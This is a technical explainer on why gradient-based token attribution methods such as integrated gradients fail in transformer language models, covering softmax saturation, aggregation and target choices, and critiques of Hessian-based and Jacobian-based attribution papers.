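# How gradient-based token attribution fails in transformer language models: saturation, baseline choice and generated text

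## What token attribution computes

Token attribution techniques estimate how much each token in a language model's input, a word or fragment of a word, contributed to a particular output. Each token gets a score, which software usually displays as coloured highlighting over the text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists some of the uses. An engineer may want to know whether a false statement in a machine-written summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, and a safety researcher may want to know which part of a prompt set off a harmful reply.

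Many of the standard methods use gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Gradients are quick to compute because one forward and one backward pass through the network give a score for every token at once, whereas a method that blanks out tokens one by one needs a new run for each. But the methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied several of them to one film review and found that the word "eastwood" ranked top under one gradient method, bottom under another and in the middle under a third. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It traces much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that are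 built into the methods and that users rarely see.

### How a language model writes

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. It cannot do arithmetic on a token as such, so it first looks each one up in a table that holds one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, with $d$ often in the thousands. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, a stack of layers then refines the vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum. At each position, a layer gathers information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, transforms it, and adds the result to the vector already there. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one raw score for every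 token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. With only three candidates and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Every probability depends on every logit, so a token can become more probable because its own logit rose or because another token's fell. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and does not depend on any other token's logit. In this example, $3 - 1 = 2 = \log(0.844/0.114)$, up to rounding.

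To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Nguyen's example is a prompt asking for a French translation of "The dog is black.", to which the model answers "Le chien est noir." By the time the model reaches "noir", the words "Le chien est" have become part of its input. They are the generated prefix. The probability of a whole output $y_1, \dots, y_T$ given a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

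$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

If the four French words had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the sentence would have a probability of about 0.62. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle for long answers. The formula also works for existing text. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) feed the original response back into the model and read off each token's probability, so the model doesn't generate a different response.

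### Gradients at a point and along a path

An attribution method explains a single number, the target score $S$. This can be the logit of the produced token, its probability, its log-probability, or the log-probability of a whole answer. Tokens are discrete, so the methods differentiate $S$ with respect to the token embeddings, which are continuous. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} S$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, each giving the rate at which $S$ changes with one coordinate of $x_i$.

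The plain gradient measures sensitivity. Gradient times input goes a step further and multiplies the sensitivity by what is actually there, usually as a dot product:

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i} S \cdot x_i$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains the product of gradient and input by analogy with linear models, whose users routinely inspect each coefficient multiplied by the value of its feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this product differs from the gradient alone with a model of future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the next dollar is better put in the second. But if the investor has \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000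 in the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and the second for \$10,000.

Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the gradient at the input with an average of gradients along a path. The path starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$. For each single coordinate $j$ of the embeddings,

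$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

No computer evaluates this integral exactly for a large network. In practice one takes $m$ evenly spaced points on the path and averages the gradients there:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j \approx (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}$$

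"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" lists properties that any attribution ought to have and derives IG as a method that has them. One of these is sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradients can violate this. For example, let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the output has gone from 0 to 1. With a baseline of 0, IG averages the slope over the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Gradients fail in a similar way when a language model is confident.

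That answer is also an instance of completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the target score at the input and at the baseline:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = S(x) - S(x')$$

Completeness gives a practical check on the finite sum. With five steps, the sum for the function above uses the slopes at $x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at two of these points, so the sum is 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the completeness residual. With 25 steps, the sum is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to check the total every time. A small residual shows only that the sum has converged, because a method can still divide the right total among the wrong tokens.

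IG has three other properties by design. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they are implemented differently. An input that has no effect on the function's output scores zero. The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of the scores for each.

### A case where everything agrees

In a simple example, a model's target score is linear in the embeddings. The input has two tokens, "not" and "good", with embeddings $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. The model takes the dot product of the first embedding with the weights $(-3, 1)$ and of the second with $(1, 1)$, then adds the two results and a constant of 0.5. "Not" contributes $-3 + 2 = -1$, "good" contributes $2 + 1 = 3$, and the target score is $-1 + 3 + 0.5 = 2.5$.

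The gradient with respect to each embedding is that embedding's weights, so gradient times input gives $-1$ for "not" and $3$ for "good". IG from an all-zero baseline gives the same scores with any number of steps, because the gradient is constant. The scores sum to 2, which is the target score of 2.5 minus the 0.5 that the model returns for the all-zero input. Occlusion replaces one embedding at a time with zeros and subtracts the new score from the original. It also gives $2.5 - 3.5 = -1$ for "not" and $2.5 - (-0.5) = 3$ for "good". Ancona and colleagues proved that this agreement holds for linear models in general.

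This holds because the gradient is the same everywhere, so the path from the baseline makes no difference and removing one token has the same effect whatever the other tokens are. When the gradient varies, none of this holds in general. Consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path. Occlusion gives 1 to each input because zeroing either one reduces the output to 0, so the two scores add up to twice the output. A method that switches the inputs on one after the other, and averages over both orders, gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the first and last of these answers and concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". The axioms therefore rule out some methods but don't determine a single correct division of credit.

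### One number per token

Gradients and IG produce a number for every coordinate of every embedding, so getting one score per token requires combining that token's numbers. The two common methods are to add them with their signs, as the dot product in gradient times input does, and to take a norm, such as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which discards the signs. The choice matters even in the linear example, which has no other source of error.

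| Method | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed sum | −1 | 3 |
| IG from zero baseline, signed sum | −1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 3.61 | 2.24 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 3.16 | 1.41 |

"Not" scores higher than "good" under the L2 norm because its two coordinates contribute $-3$ and $2$, which largely cancel in a sum but not in a norm. "Not" receives 25% of the attribution mass (its share of the total absolute score) under the signed sum and 62% under the L2 norm of the same products. Only the signed sum preserves completeness and shows whether a token pushed the score up or down. Published work calls both "gradient times input". *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, uses the term for a signed dot product, while *GlobEnc* (2022), a study of attribution in transformer encoders, uses it for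 an L2 norm.

In tests on the encoder model BERT, the signed sum does much worse than the norm, contrary to what the algebra might lead one to expect. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial tokens in film reviews and let them determine the label. They confirmed that the trained model relied on these tokens. It scored close to 100% on a test set where only the planted tokens gave the answer, while a matching model trained without them scored 50%. The correct attribution was therefore known. With a single planted token in short reviews, the norm of the plain gradient ranked that token first 99% of the time, compared with 41 to 43% for the signed mean of the same gradient and 29% for signed gradient times input. The BERT result does not generalize to all models, since signed gradient times input found the planted token every time on an LSTM, an older recurrent type of network.

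*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) scored the words of an English text and of its translations, and measured how well the scores of matching words correlated. Replacing a signed mean with an L2 norm raised the correlation from 0.06 to 0.72 for gradient times input and from 0.19 to 0.61 for IG. This is weaker evidence than the planted-token experiment, because scores can be stable across languages and still be wrong. Both experiments used classifiers, so the advantage of norms may not carry over to models that generate text.

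### Checking scores against the model

These tests are meant to measure faithfulness, or how well attributions match what changes the model's output. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how well the scores agree with what a human would have highlighted. The most common check is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored tokens first and measures how fast the target score falls. The insertion test starts with those tokens blanked out, restores them in order of score and measures the rise. In the linear example, the signed scores rank "good" first, and deleting it lowers the target score from 2.5 to $-0.5$. The norms rank "not" first, and deleting it raises the score to 3.5, so the norms fail the test. For generated text, Nguyen advises deleting tokens from the prompt and re-scoring the original answer, because generating a new one would test something else. The main weakness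 of these tests is that the score may fall only because the altered text is unlike anything the model saw in training. Huang and Chan (2026) point out this mismatch in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the input.

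### Three choices

An analyst who has settled on IG and a signed sum still has three choices to make when explaining "noir". The first is the target score. It could be the logit of "noir", its probability, or, to explain why the model wrote black rather than brown, a contrastive target such as the logit of "noir" minus the logit of "brun". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses contrastive targets throughout. The second choice is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding for text, but other baselines give other scores. The third is whether to attribute the score to the prompt alone or also to "Le chien est", which the model wrote itself. Those words help to predict the next word but are not the reason the dog is black.

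## Why gradients fade when the model is confident

A confident language model resembles the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where the output has stopped rising. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so once a token holds nearly all the probability, raising its logit further barely changes its probability. The output is then saturated, meaning that small changes to the input hardly affect it, although a large change would. Gradient-based attribution scores become very small as a result. Whether they are also wrong depends on the target score, the tokens that share the remaining probability and the precision of the arithmetic.

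### The factor p(1 − p)

The log-probability of the produced token $t$ is the easiest target score to differentiate. From the softmax formula,

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to a logit $z_k$ is 1 if $k$ is the produced token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k=t] - p_k$$

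The gradient of the produced token's log-probability with respect to the logits is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that token and zeros elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the model produces the first, the derivatives are 0.156, −0.114 and −0.042. They sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

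The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_k} = p_t\,(\mathbf{1}[k=t] - p_k)$$

The derivative of a token's softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) identifies this factor as the reason softmax adds its own saturation.

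| Derivative with respect to the token's own logit | p = 0.5 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.000999 |
| Log-probability, $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.001 |

As a token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the derivative of the probability with respect to the token's logit shrinks by a factor of about 250, and the derivative of the log-probability shrinks by a factor of 500. Both end up at about 0.001, so taking the logarithm makes little difference when the model is confident. It does help when the probability is low. If the model gives a token a probability of only 0.001, the derivative of the probability is again about 0.001, but that of the log-probability is 0.999.

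### When the ranking survives

By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the embedding of an input token is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logits, with the derivatives above as weights. If only two candidates have any real probability, the produced token $t$ and an alternative $a$, then $p_a = 1 - p_t$ and the sum simplifies to

$$\nabla_{x_i} \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\,(\nabla_{x_i} z_t - \nabla_{x_i} z_a)$$

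Confidence enters only through the factor $1 - p_t$, which is the same for every input token. The gradient shrinks but keeps its direction.

Suppose the model is choosing between "noir" and "brun". Gradient times input gives "black" 2.0 and "dog" 0.5 on the logit of "noir", and 0.5 and 1.0 on the logit of "brun". The differences are 1.5 for "black" and −0.5 for "dog". At $p$ = 0.5 the log-probability scores are 0.75 and −0.25, and at $p$ = 0.999 they are 0.0015 and −0.0005. "Black" has 75% of the attribution mass in both cases, so a display that rescales the scores before colouring the text would look identical. Attributing the probability instead would produce the same display, because at any single input its gradient is $p_t$ times the gradient of the log-probability. This equivalence fails for IG, since $p_t$ varies along the path.

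More candidates complicate matters. The general formula is

$$\nabla_{x_i} \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\sum_{k \neq t} \frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,(\nabla_{x_i} z_t - \nabla_{x_i} z_k)$$

The sum averages over the alternatives, weighting each by its share of the remaining probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent result for Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces heatmaps for image classifiers. The heatmap for a class probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. The subtraction removes image regions that the class's logit heatmap highlights but that belong to another class.

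It also means that very unlikely tokens can decide the ranking. Suppose a third candidate, "sombre", has logit scores of 1.9 for "black" and −1.0 for "dog". The differences between "noir" and "sombre" are then 0.1 and 1.5. If "brun" holds all of the remaining 0.001 probability, "black" ranks first. If "sombre" holds 90% of it and "brun" the rest, the scores are 0.00024 for "black" and 0.0013 for "dog", so "dog" ranks first. The probability of "noir" is 99.9% in both cases. The gradient shows which input tokens favoured "noir" over its most likely alternatives, and a small change in the prompt can change which alternatives those are.

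Rounding can also set some gradients to zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), a study of how small networks learn, calls this failure Softmax Collapse. When one logit is far above the rest, adding the other exponentials to the largest one doesn't change the stored sum. The leading token's probability becomes exactly 1 and the derivative for its logit exactly 0. The derivatives for the other logits can remain nonzero, because a computer can store a number that is too small to change 1 when added to it. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) examines the threshold for this failure in different number formats.

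Both papers are about training, but attribution passes the same derivatives back to the embeddings. When rounding removes one term, the gradient changes direction as well as size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1. With "noir" and "brun" as the only candidates, the term for "noir" disappears and the term for "brun" remains. The scores become −0.0005 for "black" and −0.001 for "dog", which ranks "dog" first and gives "black" the wrong sign. Computing the softmax in 32 bits prevents this until the logits differ by about 17. One repair from the training literature subtracts the average derivative from each derivative so that they sum to zero again. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* points out that this restores only $1/\kappa$ of what the leading logit's derivative lost, where $\kappa$ is the number of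 classes. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.001%.

### A saturated output in numbers

Let two inputs determine a probability through the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \sigma\big(10(x_1 + x_2) - 5\big)$$

This is a softmax over two candidates whose logits differ by $10(x_1+x_2) - 5$. At the input $(1,1)$, the difference is 15 and $f$ is 0.9999997. The gradient with respect to each input is $10f(1-f)$, or about 0.000003. At the baseline $(0,0)$, the difference is −5 and $f$ is 0.0067. By completeness, the IG scores sum to 0.9933, and since the two inputs are interchangeable, each gets about 0.497.

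IG works here because its path starts outside the flat region. The logit difference is $20\alpha - 5$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, so $f$ passes 0.5 a quarter of the way along and makes 99% of its rise in the first half. The second half adds almost nothing in this example, but in real networks it can add a lot of noise.

| Target score | Gradient times input, each input | IG from (0,0), each input |
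|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.000003 | 0.497 |
| Log-probability | 0.000003 | 2.503 |
| Logit difference | 10 | 10 |

The tiny gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes at $(1,1)$. Occlusion also gives each input a small score, only 0.0067, because setting $x_1$ to zero still leaves a logit difference of 5 and a probability of 0.9933. Either input is enough to make the model confident, so the probability falls substantially only when both are removed. Explaining what raised the probability from 0.0067 to nearly 1 requires a method that measures changes along the whole path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

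### Explaining the logit instead

The simplest way to avoid output saturation is to use the produced token's raw logit as the target score. The softmax comes after the logit, so the factor $1-p$ never enters the gradient. Miglani and colleagues note that the same choice is recommended for DeepLIFT, another attribution method, for the same reason. Using the logit removes only the saturation that softmax adds. The logit itself can still flatten because of computations inside the network, as Miglani and colleagues found in image classifiers.

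The gradient of a raw logit can change even when the model's predictions don't. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same arbitrary function $g(x)$ to all of a network's logits leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. In the "noir" example, suppose $g$ contributes −3 for "black" and 4 for "dog". The scores on the "noir" logit then go from 2.0 and 0.5 to −1.0 and 4.5, so "dog" becomes the top token even though the model's predictions are identical. The scores on the difference between the "noir" and "brun" logits are still 1.5 and −0.5.

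*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modifies an image classifier so that every logit depends strongly on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. This distorts the logit heatmap, which is supposed to locate a soccer ball, but leaves the probability heatmap unchanged. Training would not correct the distortion, because the original and modified networks have the same loss.

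The argument also applies to networks that nobody has tampered with, because training doesn't fix the common part of the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients usually look sensible anyway because they reflect an implicit model of what inputs of each class look like, rather than how the network tells classes apart. When they trained image classifiers to strengthen this implicit model, the gradients became more explanatory, and when they weakened it, the gradients became less so. Strengthening it also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 78.0% to 72.2%. Because the common part of the logits isn't fixed, they also warn against measuring deletion tests by the change in a logit and recommend using the change in probability or accuracy instead.

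Practical advice is divided. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities in general, and for IG in particular, but says that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that, on images, explaining logits located the relevant pixels better for both IG-type methods and plain gradients. The case for probabilities is that they don't change when the same amount is added to every logit, but such shifts may be harmless in the particular networks the benchmark tested. The difference between two logits is also unaffected by these shifts, and its gradient doesn't fade when the model is confident. This is the main attraction of a contrastive target, though someone has to choose the alternative.

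### Why curvature does not cure saturation

Some recent methods use second derivatives. A function's second derivatives together form its Hessian, which measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that when the gradient vanishes, curvature accounts for the remaining change in the output. This is true at a minimum like that of $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, where the gradient is 0 but the second derivative is 2, which determines exactly how $f$ rises.

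On a plateau, however, the Hessian can fail along with the gradient. One of HETA's examples is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(0,0)$. The first and second derivatives are all zero there, so neither the gradient nor the Hessian reflects that moving to $(2.1, 0)$ raises the output to 0.1. The paper's smooth example, $\log(1 + e^u)$ for very negative $u$, has the same problem, since its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045 at $u = -10$.

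The log-probability of a confident token is also nearly flat. With two candidates and a logit difference of $m$, the first derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $m$ is $1-p$ and the second is $-p(1-p)$. At $p$ = 0.999 these are 0.001 and −0.000999. Suppose removing some evidence would reduce the logit difference from 6.9 to 0, and the probability to 0.5. The log-probability would fall by 0.692. The estimated fall is 0.007 using the gradient alone and 0.031 using both gradient and curvature, which is still only 4% of the true change.

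The same holds for the embeddings of a full model. If $G$ is the matrix of logit gradients, then

$$\nabla^2_x \log p_t = -\,G^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,G + \sum_k (\mathbf{1}[k=t] - p_k)\,\nabla^2_x z_k$$

The first term comes from the curvature of the softmax, and the second comes from the curvature of the network. As $p_t$ approaches 1, the matrix in the first term and the weights in the second all go to zero. The Hessian therefore goes to zero along with the gradient, unless the derivatives of the logits grow without limit.

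Rescaling a faint Hessian would help only if the Hessian contained something that the gradient lacks. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) show in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that it often does not. They studied ReLU networks, whose logits are locally linear, so only the first term remains. They proved that if the top class has a probability near 1 and many other classes share the rest evenly, the Hessian has essentially one direction, which is parallel to the gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, explanations with and without the Hessian were nearly the same when the classifier was confident and differed noticeably when it was unsure, which is when saturation is not the problem.

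A language model differs from this setting because its logits are not locally linear and the remaining probability may be spread unevenly over a few tokens. The first term is still exactly parallel to the gradient if there is only one alternative token, but it can have other directions if there are several with unequal probabilities. The result of Singla and colleagues therefore does not rule out that curvature adds something, and finding out how much would take an experiment on language models.

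### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use second-order information without computing the Hessian of the network. Let $y$ be the last hidden vector, from which the final matrix $W$ produces the logits $z = Wy$. The Jacobian $J_i = \partial y/\partial x_i$ records how each coordinate of $y$ responds to each coordinate of input token $i$. For any chosen direction $v$ in the space of $y$, the score is

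$$\text{Influence}_i = \lVert v^\top J_i \rVert_2$$

This score is, to first order, the largest movement of $y$ along $v$ that a unit change in the embedding can cause. One backward pass computes it for all tokens. If $v$ is the row of $W$ for the produced token, the score is the norm of that token's logit gradient. Liu and colleagues call this version Semantic Scope.

Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence between the original prediction and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the first informative term is quadratic. This is a genuine valley, where curvature is the right tool. For a small change $\delta$ in the embedding,

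$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J_i^\top F J_i\,\delta, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

Averaged over random directions of $\delta$, this is proportional to $\sum_r \lambda_r \lVert u_r^\top J_i\rVert_2^2$, where $u_r$ and $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix $F$. Fisher Scope keeps only the leading direction $u_1$ and drops $\lambda_1$, which is the same for every input token. The leading direction accounted for about 37% of the total on average, but using 256 directions improved the results only marginally.

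The method avoids fading because it drops $\lambda_1$. With two candidates, $F$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of $w_t - w_a$ with itself, where $w_t$ and $w_a$ are the candidates' rows in $W$. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ shrinks with $p(1-p)$, just like the gradient of the probability. The direction $u_1$ is that of $w_t - w_a$ at any confidence, so the Fisher score is the norm of the gradient of $z_t - z_a$, up to a constant. In this case it ranks tokens exactly as the norm of the log-probability gradient does, so the normalisation restores the size of the scores, but the curvature adds no new ranking. Dropping $\lambda_1$ also means that scores for different predictions are no longer comparable, because $\lambda_1$ measured how easily each prediction could change.

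Temperature Scope takes $v$ to be the direction of $y$ itself and so explains the length of $y$, written $\beta$. If the direction stays fixed, a longer $y$ scales up all the logits and makes the distribution sharper. Its entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta V$$

where $V$ is the variance of the logits divided by $\beta$, under the model's own probabilities. This rate also goes to zero as one token takes all the probability, and the method drops it in the same way because every input token shares it.

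Liu and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets, using six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. LAMBADA contains passages whose last word depends on distant context, and IWSLT2017 contains German-to-English translations. They replaced the highest-ranked 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the changes in the correct token's log-probability into one score. More negative scores are better, and random deletion scored between −0.18 and −0.42. The table compares the best Scope score with the better of the IG and gradient times input scores in each of the 12 settings.

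| Model | LAMBADA, best Scope | LAMBADA, best baseline | IWSLT2017, best Scope | IWSLT2017, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.32 | −1.28 | −1.09 | −1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −1.17 | −1.12 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.86 | −1.72 | −1.38 | −1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.55 | −1.39 | −1.20 | −1.12 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.67 | −1.56 | −1.39 | −1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.81 | −1.70 | −1.20 | −1.34 |

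The Scopes performed significantly better in 10 of the 12 settings. On translation, the result for Qwen2.5 1.5B was inconclusive, and IG was clearly better for Gemma-3 4B. IG's advantage there depended on deleting tokens by replacing them with zero vectors. With padding tokens instead, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 settings.

These gains are real but mostly modest. The comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because it sets the best of three against the best of two, chosen on the same passages used for the test. Semantic Scope, an ordinary gradient norm, came within 0.03 of the best Scope on both LLaMA models but trailed it by 0.14 to 0.21 on the Qwen models. The baselines all explain the target logit, so the experiment doesn't show whether Fisher Scope beats its closest relatives, the gradients of a log-probability or of a logit difference. It also averages confident and uncertain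 predictions together. Liu and colleagues recommend Fisher Scope for uncertain cases, such as a line of Dante that a model could translate in many ways, where choosing a single target token would be arbitrary.

### HETA

HETA combines three quantities into one score for the influence of token $i$ on the produced token at position $T$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i + \gamma\, \mathcal{I}_i\big)$$

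$M_T[i]$ is the token's share of the attention flow that ends at position $T$, weighted by the size of the vectors that attention passes on. $S_i$ measures the Hessian of the log-probability around the token's embedding. $\mathcal{I}_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the token present and with it masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 by default.

Of the three, only masking can directly reveal a large change in output beyond a plateau, because it removes the input and measures the result. In the sigmoid example at $(1,1)$, the curvature of the log-probability for one input is about 0.00003, while the KL divergence from zeroing that input is 0.0067, roughly 200 times larger. But masking removes one token at a time, so it understates the importance of inputs that can substitute for each other. It also requires a separate run for each token.

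The paper presents the Hessian as a way to capture interactions between tokens. However, its main formula for $S_i$ perturbs token $i$ and measures the effect on that token's own gradient, which leaves out interactions with other tokens. The appendix defines $S_i$ differently and includes those interactions.

The paper's ablations, which remove parts of the method, only partly support the doubts about curvature. With all the weight on the Hessian, agreement with the labelled evidence tokens was 0.68 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for masking alone and 0.89 for weighting the two equally. The Hessian therefore did worse than masking on its own but improved the combination. Replacing it with squared gradients lowered the F1 score from 0.89 to 0.81. Two other ablations gave results that are hard to reconcile. The F1 score was 0.79 with the attention weights removed and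 0.74 with them made equal for all tokens, but equal weights multiply every score by the same constant and so cannot change the ranking.

A larger problem is that the headline result is impossible under the metric's published definition. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 test paragraphs by joining an irrelevant passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. Their Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA) metric normalises the attribution scores in each paragraph to sum to one, then subtracts the total on the story from the total on the evidence tokens in the science passage. DSA must therefore lie between −1 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if all the attribution falls on the evidence. The paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and 3.35 to 3.78 for ReAgent, its closest competitor. IG's scores, from −0.28 to −0.41, are within the possible range. The published numbers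 must come from a different calculation, and until someone identifies it, neither the scores nor the gaps between them have a clear meaning.

The evidence labels came from two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the paper's table describes them as human annotations. Pramanik and colleagues kept only the tokens that both models marked. Two human experts then labelled 200 of the paragraphs. Compared with their labels, the automatic ones had a precision of about 0.93 and a recall of about 0.88. This is good evidence that the automatic labels mark where the answer appears in the text, but it doesn't show that the tested model used those words, so DSA measures plausibility more than faithfulness. For example, a model asked where photosynthesis takes place may answer from its training instead of the passage, and a faithful attribution would then give the passage little weight.

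HETA's results on other metrics don't depend on these labels, but the size of its advantage varies widely between them. Soft-NC perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how much the output shifts. On this metric, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J on a test of long-range context, while the best competitor scored 2.05. On a standard deletion test with the same model and data, HETA scored 0.60, the GiLOT method 0.59 and IG 0.52, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04 between runs.

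## Why integrated gradients can still be noisy

Integrated gradients can still be noisy because the average includes every gradient from the flat part of the path, and those gradients can be large. Sarpong and Commey, however, express the usual view that averaging gradients over enough steps of the path reduces the effects of saturation.

### Large gradients on a flat path

The rate at which the target score changes along the path is a sum over all the coordinates:

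$$\frac{dS}{d\alpha} = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}$$

Where the output is flat along the path, the features' contributions sum to zero, but individual contributions can be large and cancel. If two features both go from 0 to 1, gradients of $+g$ and $-g$ leave the output unchanged for any $g$. IG averages each feature's gradients separately, so when $g$ is positive, the first feature gets a positive score and the second an equal negative one. These scores add nothing to the total, so completeness still holds exactly.

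For example, take this function with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min\big(1,\,2(x_1+x_2)\big) + 0.01\sin\big(300(x_1-x_2)\big)$$

The first term rises from 0 to 1 in the first quarter of the path and then stays flat. The second term is a ripple that adds or subtracts at most 0.01, and it is zero everywhere on the path because $x_1 = x_2$ there. But its slope on the path is $0.01 \times 300 = 3$ for $x_1$ and $-3$ for $x_2$. The ripple therefore changes the IG scores from 0.5 for each feature to 3.5 for $x_1$ and −2.5 for $x_2$, which still sum to 1.

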